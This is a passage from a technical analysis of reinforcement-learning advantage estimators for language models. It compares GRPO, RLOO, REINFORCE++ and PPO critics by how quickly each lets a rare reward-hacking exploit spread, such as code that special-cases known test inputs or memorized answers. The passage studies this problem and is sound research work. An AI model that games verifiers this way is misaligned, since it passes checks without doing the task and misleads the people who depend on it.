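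So normalizing over the whole batch removes the extra weight on hard prompts only when hard and easy prompts are well mixed. If a curriculum puts the hard prompts in the same batches, or the model still fails at nearly everything, much of the extra weight returns, and it can be larger than GRPO's. An exploit that appears early in training, before the model can solve much else, would get the biggest boost.

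Hu and colleagues expect the mean and standard deviation to settle to constants in batches of 1,024 or more, but this requires many passes as well as many rollouts. If every prompt in the batch had a pass rate of 0.001, a batch of 1,024 would contain no pass 36 percent of the time. In the batch-mean version, a pass would have an advantage of 32 if it were the only one, 23 if there were two and 18 if there were three. Each pass would then largely determine the standard deviation used to normalize it, which is the objection to GRPO in the proof.

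Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* that dividing by a small batch standard deviation destabilized training on easy math problems. As the model's answers became almost all alike, the standard deviation fell and the gradients grew too large. Subtracting the mean without dividing worked better. On hard problems, the standard deviation stayed fairly high and the two rules performed about equally well.

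### What clipping does to a large advantage

Gradient clipping scales down the whole update when its norm exceeds a threshold, which Wei and colleagues set at 1.0 for their language models. An advantage of 32 does not necessarily trigger clipping, because the update averages over 1,024 rollouts, so the single passing rollout contributes about 1/32 of its own log-probability gradient. If the trainer makes a single update from the batch, clipping begins only when that gradient's norm exceeds about 32. Whether it does depends on the model and on how the loss averages tokens. Clipping scales every prompt's contribution by the same factor, so it can undo some of the boost to a sparse batch but does not change how GRPO weights prompts relative to each other.

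The optimizer also offsets part of the boost. AdamW, which most developers use, divides the gradient by a running average of its past size, and Wei and colleagues point out that this makes updates largely insensitive to the gradient's scale. With their settings, the average reaches back roughly 1,000 steps. Dividing by it would therefore cancel a lasting boost, but only part of a boost on one unusual step.

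Ratio clipping applies to each token separately. With the common setting of 0.2, a passing rollout stops raising a token's probability once it reaches 1.2 times its value when the model generated the rollout. An advantage of 32 may take fewer updates to reach that limit than an advantage of 1, but the limit is the same for both, apart from any overshoot on the last update.

This limit applies only if the trainer makes several updates from one batch. On the first update, the old and new probabilities are equal, so the clip does nothing. Xu and Wang (2026) make this point in *Learning to Use Tools* about their own GRPO run, which made one update per batch. With one update per batch, only gradient clipping and the optimizer limit the size of the step that a large advantage produces.

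### Do per-prompt baselines invite reward hacking?

REINFORCE++'s reputation for resisting reward hacking comes from its own paper. An early version was subtitled *An Efficient RLHF Algorithm with Robustness to Both Prompt and Reward Models*. Liu and colleagues summarize the paper as arguing that optimizing too much within a single prompt can lead to reward hacking and poor generalization, especially when the responses are not diverse. Murphy repeats the idea as fact, writing that RLOO's separate baselines "can lead to overfitting on simpler prompts and vulnerability to reward hacking."

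The November 2025 version is more cautious. It lists three faults of normalizing within a prompt: bias, instability and overfitting to particular prompts. Reward hacking comes up only in the discussion of one experiment, where Hu and colleagues describe GRPO's training curves as "suggesting" that it was hacking the reward model. In the next sentence, however, they state without qualification that REINFORCE++ avoids the hacking seen in per-prompt methods.

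The baseline proof counts against the early claim because it shows that replacing a per-prompt baseline with a batch-wide one doesn't change the expected push toward an exploit, apart from the effect of the shared divisor. A group with a single exploit gets extra weight because of GRPO's divisor. RLOO doesn't divide, so this extra weight is no reason to suspect it.

Hu and colleagues discuss hacking directly only in their general chat experiment. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 20,000 prompts, using a reward model trained on about 700,000 human preferences. GRPO's reward and its KL divergence from the starting model both rose fast. REINFORCE++ gained reward more steadily, with a much smaller divergence.

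A large divergence shows that a model has changed a lot, but the change need not be an exploit. If GRPO had been exploiting the reward model, its score on a separate benchmark should have been lower. On Chat-Arena-Hard it scored 46.8, against 46.7 for REINFORCE++, and its responses were only 3 percent longer, at 860 tokens against 832. RLOO fits the claim slightly better, with a score of 44.6 and the longest responses, at 866 tokens. The methods also differed in more than normalization. GRPO and RLOO sampled four rollouts per prompt while REINFORCE++ sampled one, and GRPO normally handles the KL penalty differently.

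Hu and colleagues also tested for overfitting, which is closer to an exploit. They trained on only 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and tested on the 2025 AIME. The REINFORCE++ run normalized advantages across the whole batch and used several rollouts per prompt.

| | Training problems, one attempt | New problems, one attempt | New problems, solved within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
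| GRPO | 95.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| REINFORCE++ | 71.0% | 2.5% | 40.0% |

The GRPO model may well have memorized the 30 answers. A memorized answer passes the verifier without any mathematics, so it would count as an exploit. But Hu and colleagues inferred overfitting from the scores and did not report how many responses skipped the reasoning. REINFORCE++ also learned the training problems more slowly and had not finished learning them. Its better result on new problems could mean that it would still generalize better after learning them fully, or only that it had not yet trained long enough to overfit in the same way. Comparing the methods at equal training accuracy would help distinguish these explanations.

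On logic puzzles about knights who tell the truth and knaves who lie, REINFORCE++ averaged 62.1 and GRPO 55.7. The gap was widest, at 36 to 20, on puzzles with eight characters, more than either model had seen in training. GRPO's responses were also shorter, at about 600 tokens compared with 1,000, which Hu and colleagues interpret as a possible sign of memorization. The differences were smaller in the other two comparisons. After training on a standard set of math problems, REINFORCE++ scored about two points higher than GRPO on the 2024 AIME and one point higher on another competition set, but one point lower on problems like those in training. On problems that a model had to solve with Python, the group-mean version of REINFORCE++ averaged 24.10 percent, GRPO 22.58 and PPO 21.85.

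Hu and colleagues did not measure an exploit rate in any of these experiments. The results are some evidence that batch-wide normalization generalizes better, but they do not establish that it slows reward hacking.

### Hybrid rules

Liu and colleagues tested the combination of group mean and batch standard deviation without the rest of REINFORCE++. They trained base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 128 prompts per step with eight rollouts each, for the same total of 1,024 as in the example above. On both easy and hard math problems, dividing by the batch standard deviation gave better accuracy than dividing by the group's. They think this helped by making the gradients smaller. If so, a lower learning rate might have helped GRPO in the same way.

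They then combined this rule with a loss that weights every token equally, and called the result Lite PPO. It beat GRPO and DAPO on the base models. They compared only accuracy, and they had removed many problems whose answer was "True" or "False" because models got those right from faulty reasoning. That made sense for their purpose, but it also removed some of the prompts that were easiest to exploit.

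Other comparisons have no consistent winner. Hu and colleagues cite ScaleRL, a 16,000-GPU-hour study that found batch normalization "slightly superior" to GRPO's. Li, Jiang and colleagues compared dividing by the group and batch standard deviations in ten combinations of model and dataset, using rewards of 0 and 1 based on a single responder's titles. The group standard deviation scored higher in six, by up to 1.2 points, and the batch standard deviation in four, by at most 0.35.

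RLOO++ takes RLOO's leave-one-out advantages, subtracts their batch mean and divides by their batch standard deviation. Xu and Wang then multiply by 0.3. Because RLOO's advantages are proportional to group-centered rewards, this gives the same advantages as the group-mean version of REINFORCE++, scaled by 0.3. In the sparse batch, a lone exploit would get an advantage of about 9 instead of 30, but so would a genuine solution in its place.

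Xu and Wang compared RLOO++ with other rules on an arithmetic puzzle, letting the model call a calculator. The table gives the share of 1,024 new puzzles solved.

| | One attempt | Within 16 attempts | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 35.8% | 73.7% | 0 |
| RLOO | 56.6% | 74.0% | 100 |
| RLOO++ | 56.8% | 70.8% | 100 |
| GRPO | 44.8% | 76.7% | 30 |
| DAPO | 66.0% | 76.6% | 100 |

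Batch normalization made almost no difference to RLOO's success on the first attempt and lowered its success within 16 attempts. GRPO's run collapsed after about 30 steps, which Xu and Wang attribute to its unstable group standard deviation combined with the silent groups it keeps. Dividing by the standard deviation cannot be the whole explanation, because DAPO does so too and performed best. The GRPO run also sampled at a temperature of 0.6 instead of 1.0 and used a KL penalty ten times as strong, so its collapse is weak evidence about the effect of the division alone.

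## PPO with a learned value baseline

GRPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++ give every token in a rollout the same advantage, apart from any KL penalty. PPO can give each token a different advantage, because the critic updates its prediction of the final reward as the response gets longer. A critic that has never been trained on an exploit can delay the exploit's growth, but only under some settings, and it also delays the growth of rare genuine solutions.

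### Generalized advantage estimation

Write $s_t$ for the prompt plus all tokens before token $t$, $V(s_t)$ for the critic's prediction at that point, $r_t$ for the reward at token $t$, and $T$ for the last token. When the model writes token $t$, the outlook changes by

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),$$

where $V(s_{T+1})=0$ because nothing follows the last token. PPO usually computes its advantages by generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which adds up this change and all later ones with shrinking weights:

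$$A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

The discount factor γ sets how much a later reward counts. With γ = 0.999, a pass after 200 tokens would be worth 0.82 at the start of the response, and a pass after 2,000 tokens only 0.14. Training would then favor short responses, including short exploits. Developers of language models usually set γ to 1, which removes this preference.

The other parameter, λ, controls how much the advantage relies on the critic. At λ = 0, a token's advantage is the change in the critic's prediction when the model writes that token. At λ = 1, the actual reward counts in full. If the critic were perfect, every λ would give the right update on average, and λ would affect only the noise.

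With γ = 1 and a single reward $R$ at the end, the sum becomes, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, write it,

$$A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t-1}\lambda^l\big[V(s_{t+l+1})-V(s_{t+l})\big]+\lambda^{T-t}\big[R-V(s_T)\big].$$

At λ = 1 all the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving

$$A_t=R-V(s_t).$$

The critic computes $V(s_t)$ before the model writes token $t$, so the prediction cannot depend on that token, and the baseline proof applies at every position. Even a critic that always outputs zero, or outputs random numbers, leaves the expected update unchanged before any clipping, though individual updates become noisier. At λ = 1, PPO's expected update toward a rare exploit is therefore as large as RLOO's at the same learning rate.

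### A rare exploit as the critic learns

Suppose the model starts its response to the hard prompt with a few hundred tokens of ordinary reasoning. Then, one time in a thousand, it starts a line of code that checks for a known test input. When it does, it writes 200 more tokens and the program always passes. The true probability of passing is 0.001 before the model starts that line and 1 once it has.

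The table gives the advantages under three different critics in a rollout that uses the exploit. All three critics predict roughly zero before the choice but differ in what they predict afterward.

| Prediction after the choice | λ | 100 tokens before the choice | At the choice | 100 tokens after the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (critic has never seen the exploit) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
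| 0.5 (critic has begun to recognize it) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 (critic predicts success) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0 (critic has never seen the exploit) | 0.95 | under 0.000001 | 0.00004 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 (critic has begun to recognize it) | 0.95 | 0.003 | 0.50 | 0.003 |
| 1 (critic predicts success) | 0.95 | 0.006 | 1.00 | 0 |

At λ = 1, a critic that has never seen the exploit gives every token an advantage of about 1, as RLOO does. As the critic learns to recognize the special-casing code, the advantage of tokens after the choice to special-case falls toward zero. This is correct, because any other way of finishing the exploit would also have passed.

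The tokens before the choice keep an advantage of about 1 throughout, although they did nothing to cause the pass. The 999 failing rollouts also begin with ordinary reasoning, but with an advantage of about −0.001 each, so over many batches the positive and negative updates to these earlier tokens cancel. On average the credit therefore concentrates on the choice, but in any single rollout the earlier tokens still receive noisy updates at full strength. At λ = 0.95, a good critic concentrates the credit even within one rollout, because the credit halves about every 14 tokens back from the choice.

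At λ = 1, choosing the exploit has an advantage of about 1, whatever the critic has learned. A critic that recognizes the exploit makes its reinforcement more precise without weakening it.

Once nearly all rollouts use the exploit, an accurate critic predicts success from the first token, so the advantages of exploit rollouts are about zero. When a rare genuine attempt fails, it gets an advantage close to −1 at the point where the model turns away from the exploit.

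### Critic lag when λ is below 1

At λ = 0.95, a choice made 200 tokens before the end receives $0.95^{200}$, or about 0.00004, of the final reward directly. Any other credit must come from a rise in the critic's prediction just after the choice. When the first exploit in a thousand rollouts passes the verifier, the choice that produced it gets almost no reinforcement if the critic still predicted failure at that point. The final tokens do get credit, but making them more likely makes the exploit more likely only to the extent that the model generalizes from the end of such programs to their beginning.

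How long the lag lasts depends on the critic's training target, which is often computed from the GAE advantage as $A_t+V(s_t)$. With λ = 0.95 in the target, the first exploit rollout raises the critic's predictions only near the end of the response, and each later one extends the increase to earlier tokens.

An idealized case shows the size of the effect. Suppose the critic starts at zero and fits its targets perfectly after every exploit rollout. Working through the recursion, the advantage of the choice in the $n$-th exploit rollout is

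$$\Pr\big[\text{Binomial}(200,\,0.05)\le n-1\big].$$

That is 0.00004 the first time, 0.06 the sixth time and 0.58 the eleventh. If the critic's target uses λ = 1 instead, every position after the choice has a target of 1, and the choice already gets full credit on the second exploit rollout.

With about a thousand rollouts per step, an exploit this rare appears roughly once per step, so the slower critic adds about ten steps in the ideal case. Real critics take longer because they move only part of the way toward each target, but they can be faster if they have already learned from other prompts to associate special-casing with passing.

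*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue et al., 2025) identifies this decay of the reward signal as one of two reasons PPO failed in its experiments on long reasoning. To address it, the paper's VC-PPO method trains the critic with λ = 1 while keeping λ = 0.95 for the policy. Yuan, Yue and colleagues argue that using a separately trained critic adds no bias to the policy gradient, but this is true only of the prediction that PPO subtracts at the current token. When λ is below 1, predictions at later tokens also replace part of the reward. Those predictions depend on the current token, so errors in them bias the update.

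Such an error can even reverse the sign of an advantage. For example, a prompt might have a pass rate of 0.5, while the critic, because of its earlier training, predicts only 0.3 after code that looks like special-casing. If the model chooses the exploit 200 tokens before the end of a passing rollout, that choice gets an advantage of about −0.2 with λ = 0.95, compared with 0.5 with λ = 1. With λ = 0.95, training therefore discourages the exploit until the critic's prediction is corrected. If the exploit becomes too rare to appear in the samples before then, the critic never gets the data that would correct it, so a lagging critic could in principle stop an exploit altogether.

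The critic can also make the opposite error. If it has learned to predict that special-casing will succeed, it would give the start of special-casing on a new hard prompt an advantage near 1, even if the attempt then fails.

### Rare genuine solutions wait as well

These calculations are the same whether a rollout passes through an exploit or a real solution. If one rollout in a thousand finds a real solution through an idea that appears 200 tokens before the end, and the critic has never seen that idea succeed, the idea gets the same 0.00004, and the same binomial formula applies to its later appearances. A setting that delays the first reinforcement of exploits therefore also delays learning on prompts where genuine successes are rare.

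The two delays differ only if the decisive choices come at different distances from the end. If a model reasons at length and then hard-codes an answer ten tokens from the end, that choice receives 0.60 of the reward directly at λ = 0.95. An insight 2,000 tokens from the end receives almost nothing until the critic learns to predict higher reward after it. If the critic learns slowly, a λ below 1 may therefore favor late exploits over solutions that depend on early reasoning. Raising the policy's λ to 0.99 narrows the difference, because a choice 200 tokens from the end then receives 0.13 of the reward directly.

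A better critic wouldn't solve the problem of exploits, because the critic learns to predict reward and not correctness. *TPPO* proves that the prediction with the lowest average squared error at any point in a response is the expected reward from there. After a line of special-casing code that always passes, the expected reward is 1, so a critic that predicted failure because the code was wrong would have a larger training error than one that predicted success.

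Many PPO implementations also rescale the advantages across the batch, which boosts rare passes in sparse batches, as REINFORCE++ does.

### How well real critics assign credit

The division of credit in the table assumes that the critic's prediction jumps at the right token, but recent measurements suggest that it often doesn't. *TPPO* tests the critics of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on mathematics. It estimates the probability of success at nine points in each response by sampling up to 128 continuations and counting how many reach the right answer. Between neighboring points, the critic's prediction moved in the same direction as this estimate 50.3 percent of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9 percent at the last, no better than chance. In one response, the estimate fell by 0.99 across a false claim while the critic's prediction rose slightly.

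Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found a similar pattern, which they call value flattening. During training their critic got better at telling successful responses from failing ones, but its predictions varied less and less within a response. They trace this partly to the training target. Every token in a response has the same final reward as its target, so for predictions $v_1,\dots,v_T$ with mean $\bar v$,

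$$\frac1T\sum_t(v_t-R)^2=(\bar v-R)^2+\frac1T\sum_t(v_t-\bar v)^2.$$

The last term penalizes any variation within the response. This cannot be the full explanation, because with unlimited data the true success probabilities still minimize the loss. But a critic trained on few examples of each situation may stay flat for a long time. Neighboring tokens also produce nearly identical gradients, which adds to the effect. Training the critic on only three well-separated positions per response reduced its error in tracking changes within responses by 11 to 36 percent, depending on the position.

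A critic whose predictions stay nearly flat spreads the credit for an exploit over the whole rollout, as RLOO does. At λ = 1, spreading the credit adds noise but doesn't change the exploit's expected growth. At λ = 0.95, it prolongs the lag, because the critic's prediction barely rises when the policy chooses the exploit.

Mathematical reasoning may be harder for the critic to judge than special-casing, though, because algebra mistakes can take many forms while special-casing looks much the same each time. A critic may well detect the exploit sooner than genuine progress, and with λ below 1 the exploit would then also get credit sooner. Neither paper tested this.

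### Repetitive text in Open-Reasoner-Zero

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the most favorable evidence for critics in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with PPO, using λ = γ = 1, no KL penalty and 64 responses to each of 128 prompts per step. The critic took twelve optimization steps for each policy step, which should reduce its lag behind the policy. It learned to assign lower values to text that had begun to repeat, a failure they had seen when GRPO training collapsed.

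They also compared the average advantage PPO assigned to tokens in repetitive passages with what GRPO would have assigned to the same tokens. PPO's average was more negative for most of training, which they interpret as better credit assignment.

That difference could come from the batch normalization in their PPO, or from groups where every response failed, since GRPO assigns zero advantage there. The critic's low predictions do not explain it by themselves. With λ = 1, a token in a failed response has an advantage of $0-V(s_t)$, so a lower prediction makes the advantage less negative. The largest penalty falls on the token that starts the repetition, where the prediction was still high.

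The finding does show that a critic can learn to associate a recognizable pattern in the text with the reward. Repetition lowers the chance of passing, so the critic learned to assign it a lower value. By the same process, it would learn to assign a higher value to an exploit.

### Starting values that favor short answers

A badly initialized critic can push a model toward behavior that the verifier never rewarded. Yuan and colleagues observed this when they initialized the critic from a reward model, a common practice. A reward model is trained to score complete responses and tends to give unfinished text low scores, so its predictions rise as a response gets longer. GAE adds up these rises as if they were progress, which inflates the advantages, most of all for early tokens. In their experiments, responses quickly became much shorter and accuracy fell.

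Their remedy is to train the critic on responses from a fixed policy before reinforcement learning begins. This change and the separate λ for the critic together raised accuracy on AIME competition problems from 5.6 percent with ordinary PPO to 41.9 percent, at the same response limit. GRPO reached 35.8 percent. *VAPO* (2025) adopts both changes and gives the same diagnosis, that a reward model and a critic have different objectives. According to the survey *Reinforced MLLM* (2025), VAPO also adjusts λ to the length of each response.

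If special-casing the tests takes fewer tokens than solving the task, a critic with this bias toward short answers would push the policy toward special-casing before the verifier had ever rewarded it. At λ = 1, the critic's false predictions would only make it a poor baseline, and their effect would cancel on average. This is consistent with *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, where the critic started with a random output layer and responses grew longer during training.

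VAPO also adds a loss term that directly raises the probability of correct responses. In practice "correct" means accepted by the verifier, so the term would train the model to imitate its own exploits, whatever the critic predicts.

Researchers disagree about the best λ for the policy. Yuan and colleagues got 41.3 percent on AIME with 0.95, 41.9 with 0.99, and 29.4 with 1. *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, however, reports that 1 worked better than 0.95. Its batches of 8,192 responses may have averaged out much of the noise that a lower λ is meant to reduce. The choice of λ matters for exploits because critic lag affects the expected update only when λ is below 1, and readers can't tell from the label "PPO" which setting a developer used.

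### One prediction per prompt

If token-level predictions are unreliable, developers can drop them and keep the critic. *SPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026; a different team from *TPPO*) trains a critic to predict the pass rate from the prompt alone. Every token then gets the advantage $R-V(\text{prompt})$. This resembles RLOO, except that the baseline comes from a network, so one rollout per prompt is enough.

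In the plots that motivate the change, an ordinary critic separates right from wrong responses only near the end. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the sequence-level rule averaged 48.1 percent on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 47.1 for GRPO, 46.2 for RLOO and 44.1 for ordinary PPO. The PPO score was slightly below the model's 45.0 before reinforcement learning. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PPO raised the score from 52.5 to 56.4 percent, and the sequence-level rule reached 58.1.

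The ordinary PPO runs used λ = 1, so critic lag in the sense above cannot explain their weakness. Noise from the critic's poor predictions is a more likely cause. On the hard prompt, the sequence-level rule would give every token of the first exploit an advantage of about 0.999. This rule removes any delay that a token-level critic with λ below 1 would have caused, for both exploits and genuine solutions.

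### Reward hacking under PPO

Two of these projects dismiss reward hacking as a concern, but neither tested for it. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* states that a minimal reward, 1 for a matching final answer and 0 otherwise, "leaves no room for potential reward hacking." Yuan and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero, arguing that models cannot hack a rule-based reward the way they hack a learned one.

These arguments are about the verifier, so they would apply equally to any estimator. They are also too strong even for mathematics, because both verifiers check only the final answer and so accept correct answers that were memorized or guessed. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* made guessing harder by removing multiple-choice questions. Neither project reports how often correct answers came from faulty reasoning, so their rising accuracy is not evidence that PPO resists exploits.

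Code offers more room for exploits, and *TPPO* includes a run of ordinary PPO on scientific programming tasks with a pass-or-fail reward from executing the code. The trained model, Qwen3.5-9B, improved on three of five coding benchmarks but fell from 61.9 to 57.6 percent on LiveCodeBench and from 94.7 to 93.5 percent on HumanEval. Learning to exploit the training tests could produce this pattern, but so could specializing in scientific code or unstable training. With an improved critic and the same kind of reward, the LiveCodeBench score rose to 73.1 percent, which makes instability at least as plausible an explanation. The researchers did not inspect the programs for exploits, so the drop is very weak evidence of reward hacking under PPO.

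## How long a rare exploit takes to become common under each estimator

On a prompt where only the exploit passes, the estimators differ mainly in how fast they make it common. A two-outcome model gives these speeds exactly, but it leaves out clipping, the KL penalty and the other prompts in the batch. Its times are therefore useful for comparing estimators but cannot predict the step at which an exploit becomes common in a real model.

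### The growth equation

In the two-outcome model, RLOO's expected update to $z$, the log-odds of the exploit, is $e(1-e)$, so with learning rate $\eta$ a step on this prompt raises $z$ by $\eta\,e(1-e)$ on average. A small change in $z$ changes $e$ by $e(1-e)$ times as much. Multiplying the two gives

$$\frac{de}{dt}=\eta\,[e(1-e)]^2,$$

where $t$ counts the steps that include this prompt.

A rare exploit grows slowly for two reasons. The model seldom produces it, so training seldom reinforces it. A given rise in $z$ also adds less to a small probability than to a medium one.

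GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. In a very large group that is $\sqrt{e(1-e)}$, which cancels part of the slowdown:

$$\frac{de}{dt}=\eta\,[e(1-e)]^{3/2}.$$

Rad and colleagues derive the same equation for GRPO with an error-free verifier. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) gives the underlying advantages as $\sqrt{(1-e)/e}$ for a pass and $-\sqrt{e/(1-e)}$ for a failure.

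Integrating from a starting rate $e_0$ up to one half, with $w=(1-e_0)/e_0$ for the starting odds against the exploit, gives

$$T_{\text{RLOO}}=\frac1\eta\Big(2\ln w+w-\frac1w\Big),\qquad T_{\text{GRPO}}=\frac2\eta\Big(\sqrt w-\frac1{\sqrt w}\Big).$$

The table gives these times in units of $1/\eta$, along with times for realistic group sizes.

| Estimator | From 1% to 50% | From 0.1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
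| RLOO, or PPO with λ = 1 | 108 | 1,013 |
| REINFORCE++, batch standard deviation fixed at 0.45 | 49 | 456 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 44 | 387 |
| GRPO, groups of 64 | 23 | 142 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 20 | 63 |

Dr. GRPO with groups of eight takes 8/7 as long as RLOO, or 124 and 1,158. The PPO figure assumes that the trainer doesn't rescale the advantages. With λ = 0.95 and a critic that has never been trained on the exploit, the exploit would have to appear roughly ten times before it could grow at this speed under PPO.

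The REINFORCE++ row is for a batch in which about 28 or 72 percent of rollouts pass, regardless of the results on the hard prompt. If every prompt in a batch of 1,024 were like the hard one, the batch-mean version would act as GRPO with a single group of 1,024. The time for an exploit to become common from 0.1 percent would then fall from 456 to roughly 70.

Under RLOO, the exploit stays very rare for most of the wait. Of the 1,013 units, about 905 pass before the exploit reaches 1 percent, and the climb from 10 to 50 percent takes only 13. A developer who reads a small sample of rollouts at intervals could easily see no exploits for most of the run and then see them in most of the sample.

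### Real group sizes

The very-large-group figure of 63 is far too fast for the groups that developers use. Bay and Yearick give the exact expected update for a group of $G$, averaged over the number $k$ of rollouts that pass:

$$\frac1G\sum_{k=1}^{G-1}\binom Gk e^k(1-e)^{G-k}\sqrt{k(G-k)}.$$

When the exploit's rate $e$ is much lower than $1/G$, nearly every group that contains the exploit contains it only once. GRPO's expected update is then about $\sqrt{G-1}\,e$, while RLOO's is about $e$. GRPO's update is therefore about $\sqrt{G-1}$ times as large, which is 2.65 times for groups of eight and 7.9 times for groups of 64. The large-group formula would give a factor of 32 for an exploit with a rate of 0.1 percent.

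Bay and Yearick calculate that at a pass rate of 5 percent, groups of eight rollouts achieve 54 percent of the large-group update, and that reaching 95 percent takes groups of 69. At a pass rate of 0.1 percent, the same formula gives only about 8 percent for groups of eight.

The starting rate also matters more when groups are small. With very large groups, an exploit that starts ten times rarer takes 3.2 times as long to reach a rate of one half. With groups of eight, it takes 8.9 times as long, close to the 9.4 times for RLOO. So on this prompt, GRPO as developers usually run it behaves much like RLOO with a higher learning rate.

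These curves are averages, and single runs can stray far from them because the exploit is so rare at first. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the expected update and its noise by the same factor, so their ratio on a single prompt stays the same. Wang and colleagues prove in *RAGEN-2* that a lower bound on the error of GRPO's update grows as a prompt's reward variance shrinks. The extra noise matters for the other prompts in the batch because they share the update.

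### Matching learning rates

Much of the gap between RLOO and GRPO in the table would disappear if RLOO used a higher learning rate. A fairer comparison sets the learning rates so that both rules produce equally large updates on some reference prompt. On a prompt where half the rollouts pass, GRPO's update with groups of eight is 1.86 times as large as RLOO's. If RLOO's learning rate is raised by that factor, GRPO brings the exploit from 0.1 to 50 percent 1.4 times as fast as RLOO, down from 2.6 times. The same adjustment leaves GRPO 3.6 times as fast with groups of 64 and 8 times as fast with very large groups. It eliminates the difference between RLOO and REINFORCE++ with a constant batch standard deviation.

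*F-GRPO* (2026) includes a control for update size. The method gives easy prompts less weight by multiplying GRPO's advantages by $(1-\hat\mu)^\gamma$, where $\hat\mu$ is the share of the group that passed. This also makes the average update smaller, which could improve results by itself. The control therefore runs ordinary GRPO with the learning rate reduced by the same average factor, which is one half for γ = 1.

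That average treats all pass rates between 0 and 1 as equally common. Under it, Dr. GRPO would need 2.36 times GRPO's learning rate to match it, compared with 2 times if the two are matched on evenly split prompts. Both choices are valid, but the two rules weight prompts differently, so no learning rate can make them agree on every prompt. A claim that GRPO spreads an exploit faster "at matched learning rates" therefore depends on which prompts the researchers used for the matching.

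### What Adam cancels

The growth equations assume that each step is proportional to the gradient, but Adam and AdamW divide each step by the gradient's recent size. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* that, with these optimizers and no KL penalty, multiplying every reward by the same constant leaves the updates unchanged. So under Adam without a KL penalty, dividing by a constant batch standard deviation of 0.45 doesn't make the exploit grow faster under REINFORCE++ than under RLOO, and Dr. GRPO's factor of 7/8 doesn't slow its growth.

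If the hard prompt were the only prompt in training, Adam would also remove nearly all of GRPO's lead. Almost every group that produces an update would contain exactly one pass, so GRPO's update would be 2.65 times RLOO's, a constant factor that Adam cancels. GRPO keeps its lead in ordinary training because other prompts contribute to the average that Adam divides by. GRPO's update is 1.75 times RLOO's on an evenly split prompt and 2.65 times on a prompt with one pass, and Adam cannot cancel both factors by dividing by the same number.

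The 1.5-billion-parameter comparison by Ge and colleagues fits this account. It tested GRPO, the rule without division, and a rule that divides by the batch-wide standard deviation, all with AdamW. The three rules performed alike for the first 100 steps. The prompts that still produced updates had similar pass rates then, so dividing by the group standard deviation scaled their updates by nearly the same factor. Over the next 200 steps, pass rates spread out and the rules separated, with GRPO finishing ahead of both others. A difference in overall step size would probably have separated them from the start.

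Fontana and colleagues describe two situations in which Adam can fail to cancel the scale of the advantages. The first is when gradients are about as small as the constant Adam adds to its divisor. This constant is usually $10^{-8}$, but some reinforcement-learning code uses $10^{-5}$, and papers often don't report it. The second is when the trainer makes several updates from one batch. Fontana and colleagues show that momentum can then carry a policy past the clipping limit, because Adam keeps moving in the old direction after the reward gradient has dropped to zero. A large advantage on a rare exploit can therefore change the policy more than clipping is meant to allow.

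The other situation is a KL penalty, where the scale of the advantages affects both how fast training proceeds and where it ends. If the penalty is part of the loss, with strength β, growth in the two-outcome model stops when the penalty's gradient on $z$ cancels the reward's. Under RLOO, this happens once $z$ has risen by $1/\beta$. With β = 0.2, an exploit that starts at 0.1 percent levels off at about 13 percent. Under GRPO with groups of eight and the same β, it levels off at about 99.8 percent.

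Most of that gap again comes from scale. If RLOO's β is divided by 1.86, to match the two rules on evenly split prompts, its exploit levels off at 91 percent. Still, a researcher who swaps GRPO for RLOO without changing β could see a lasting drop in hacking, and could get much of the same drop by keeping GRPO and raising β. Mroueh proves more generally that GRPO with a KL penalty settles at a higher pass rate than the starting model's. On the hard prompt, a higher pass rate means more exploits.

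### Youden's index and random verifier errors

Rad and colleagues use an equation of the same family in *Rate or Fate?* to study random verifier errors. Their verifier accepts correct answers with one probability, the true-positive rate, and wrong answers with another, the false-positive rate. The difference between them is *Youden's index*, a measure from medical testing:

$$J=\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}.$$

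A perfect verifier has $J=1$, and one that ignores the answer has $J=0$. Under GRPO with large groups, the probability $q$ of a wrong answer follows

$$\frac{dq}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(q)}\,[q(1-q)]^2,$$

where $\sigma(q)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ alone decides the direction. If $J$ is above zero, wrong answers die out. If it is below zero, they take over. At exactly zero there is no average change. Errors that leave $J$ positive only slow learning down, and Rad and colleagues estimate that training at $J=0.5$ takes about twice as long as with a perfect verifier. Dropping the division by σ, as Dr. GRPO and RLOO do, would change the speed and leave the threshold at zero.

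Qwen2.5-3B was trained with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems, using groups of eight and no KL penalty. Each unit-test verdict had a fixed chance of being flipped. The table shows accuracy on 594 other problems after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs. Accuracy before training was about 12.8 percent.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
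| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Accuracy changes sharply at zero and is almost entirely lost at −0.1. The evidence that noise does not change the final outcome is weaker, because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues take no position on where the curves would have ended. The two rows with $J=0.3$ also differ, which suggests that accepting wrong programs does more harm than rejecting correct ones.

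### Why an exploit escapes the result

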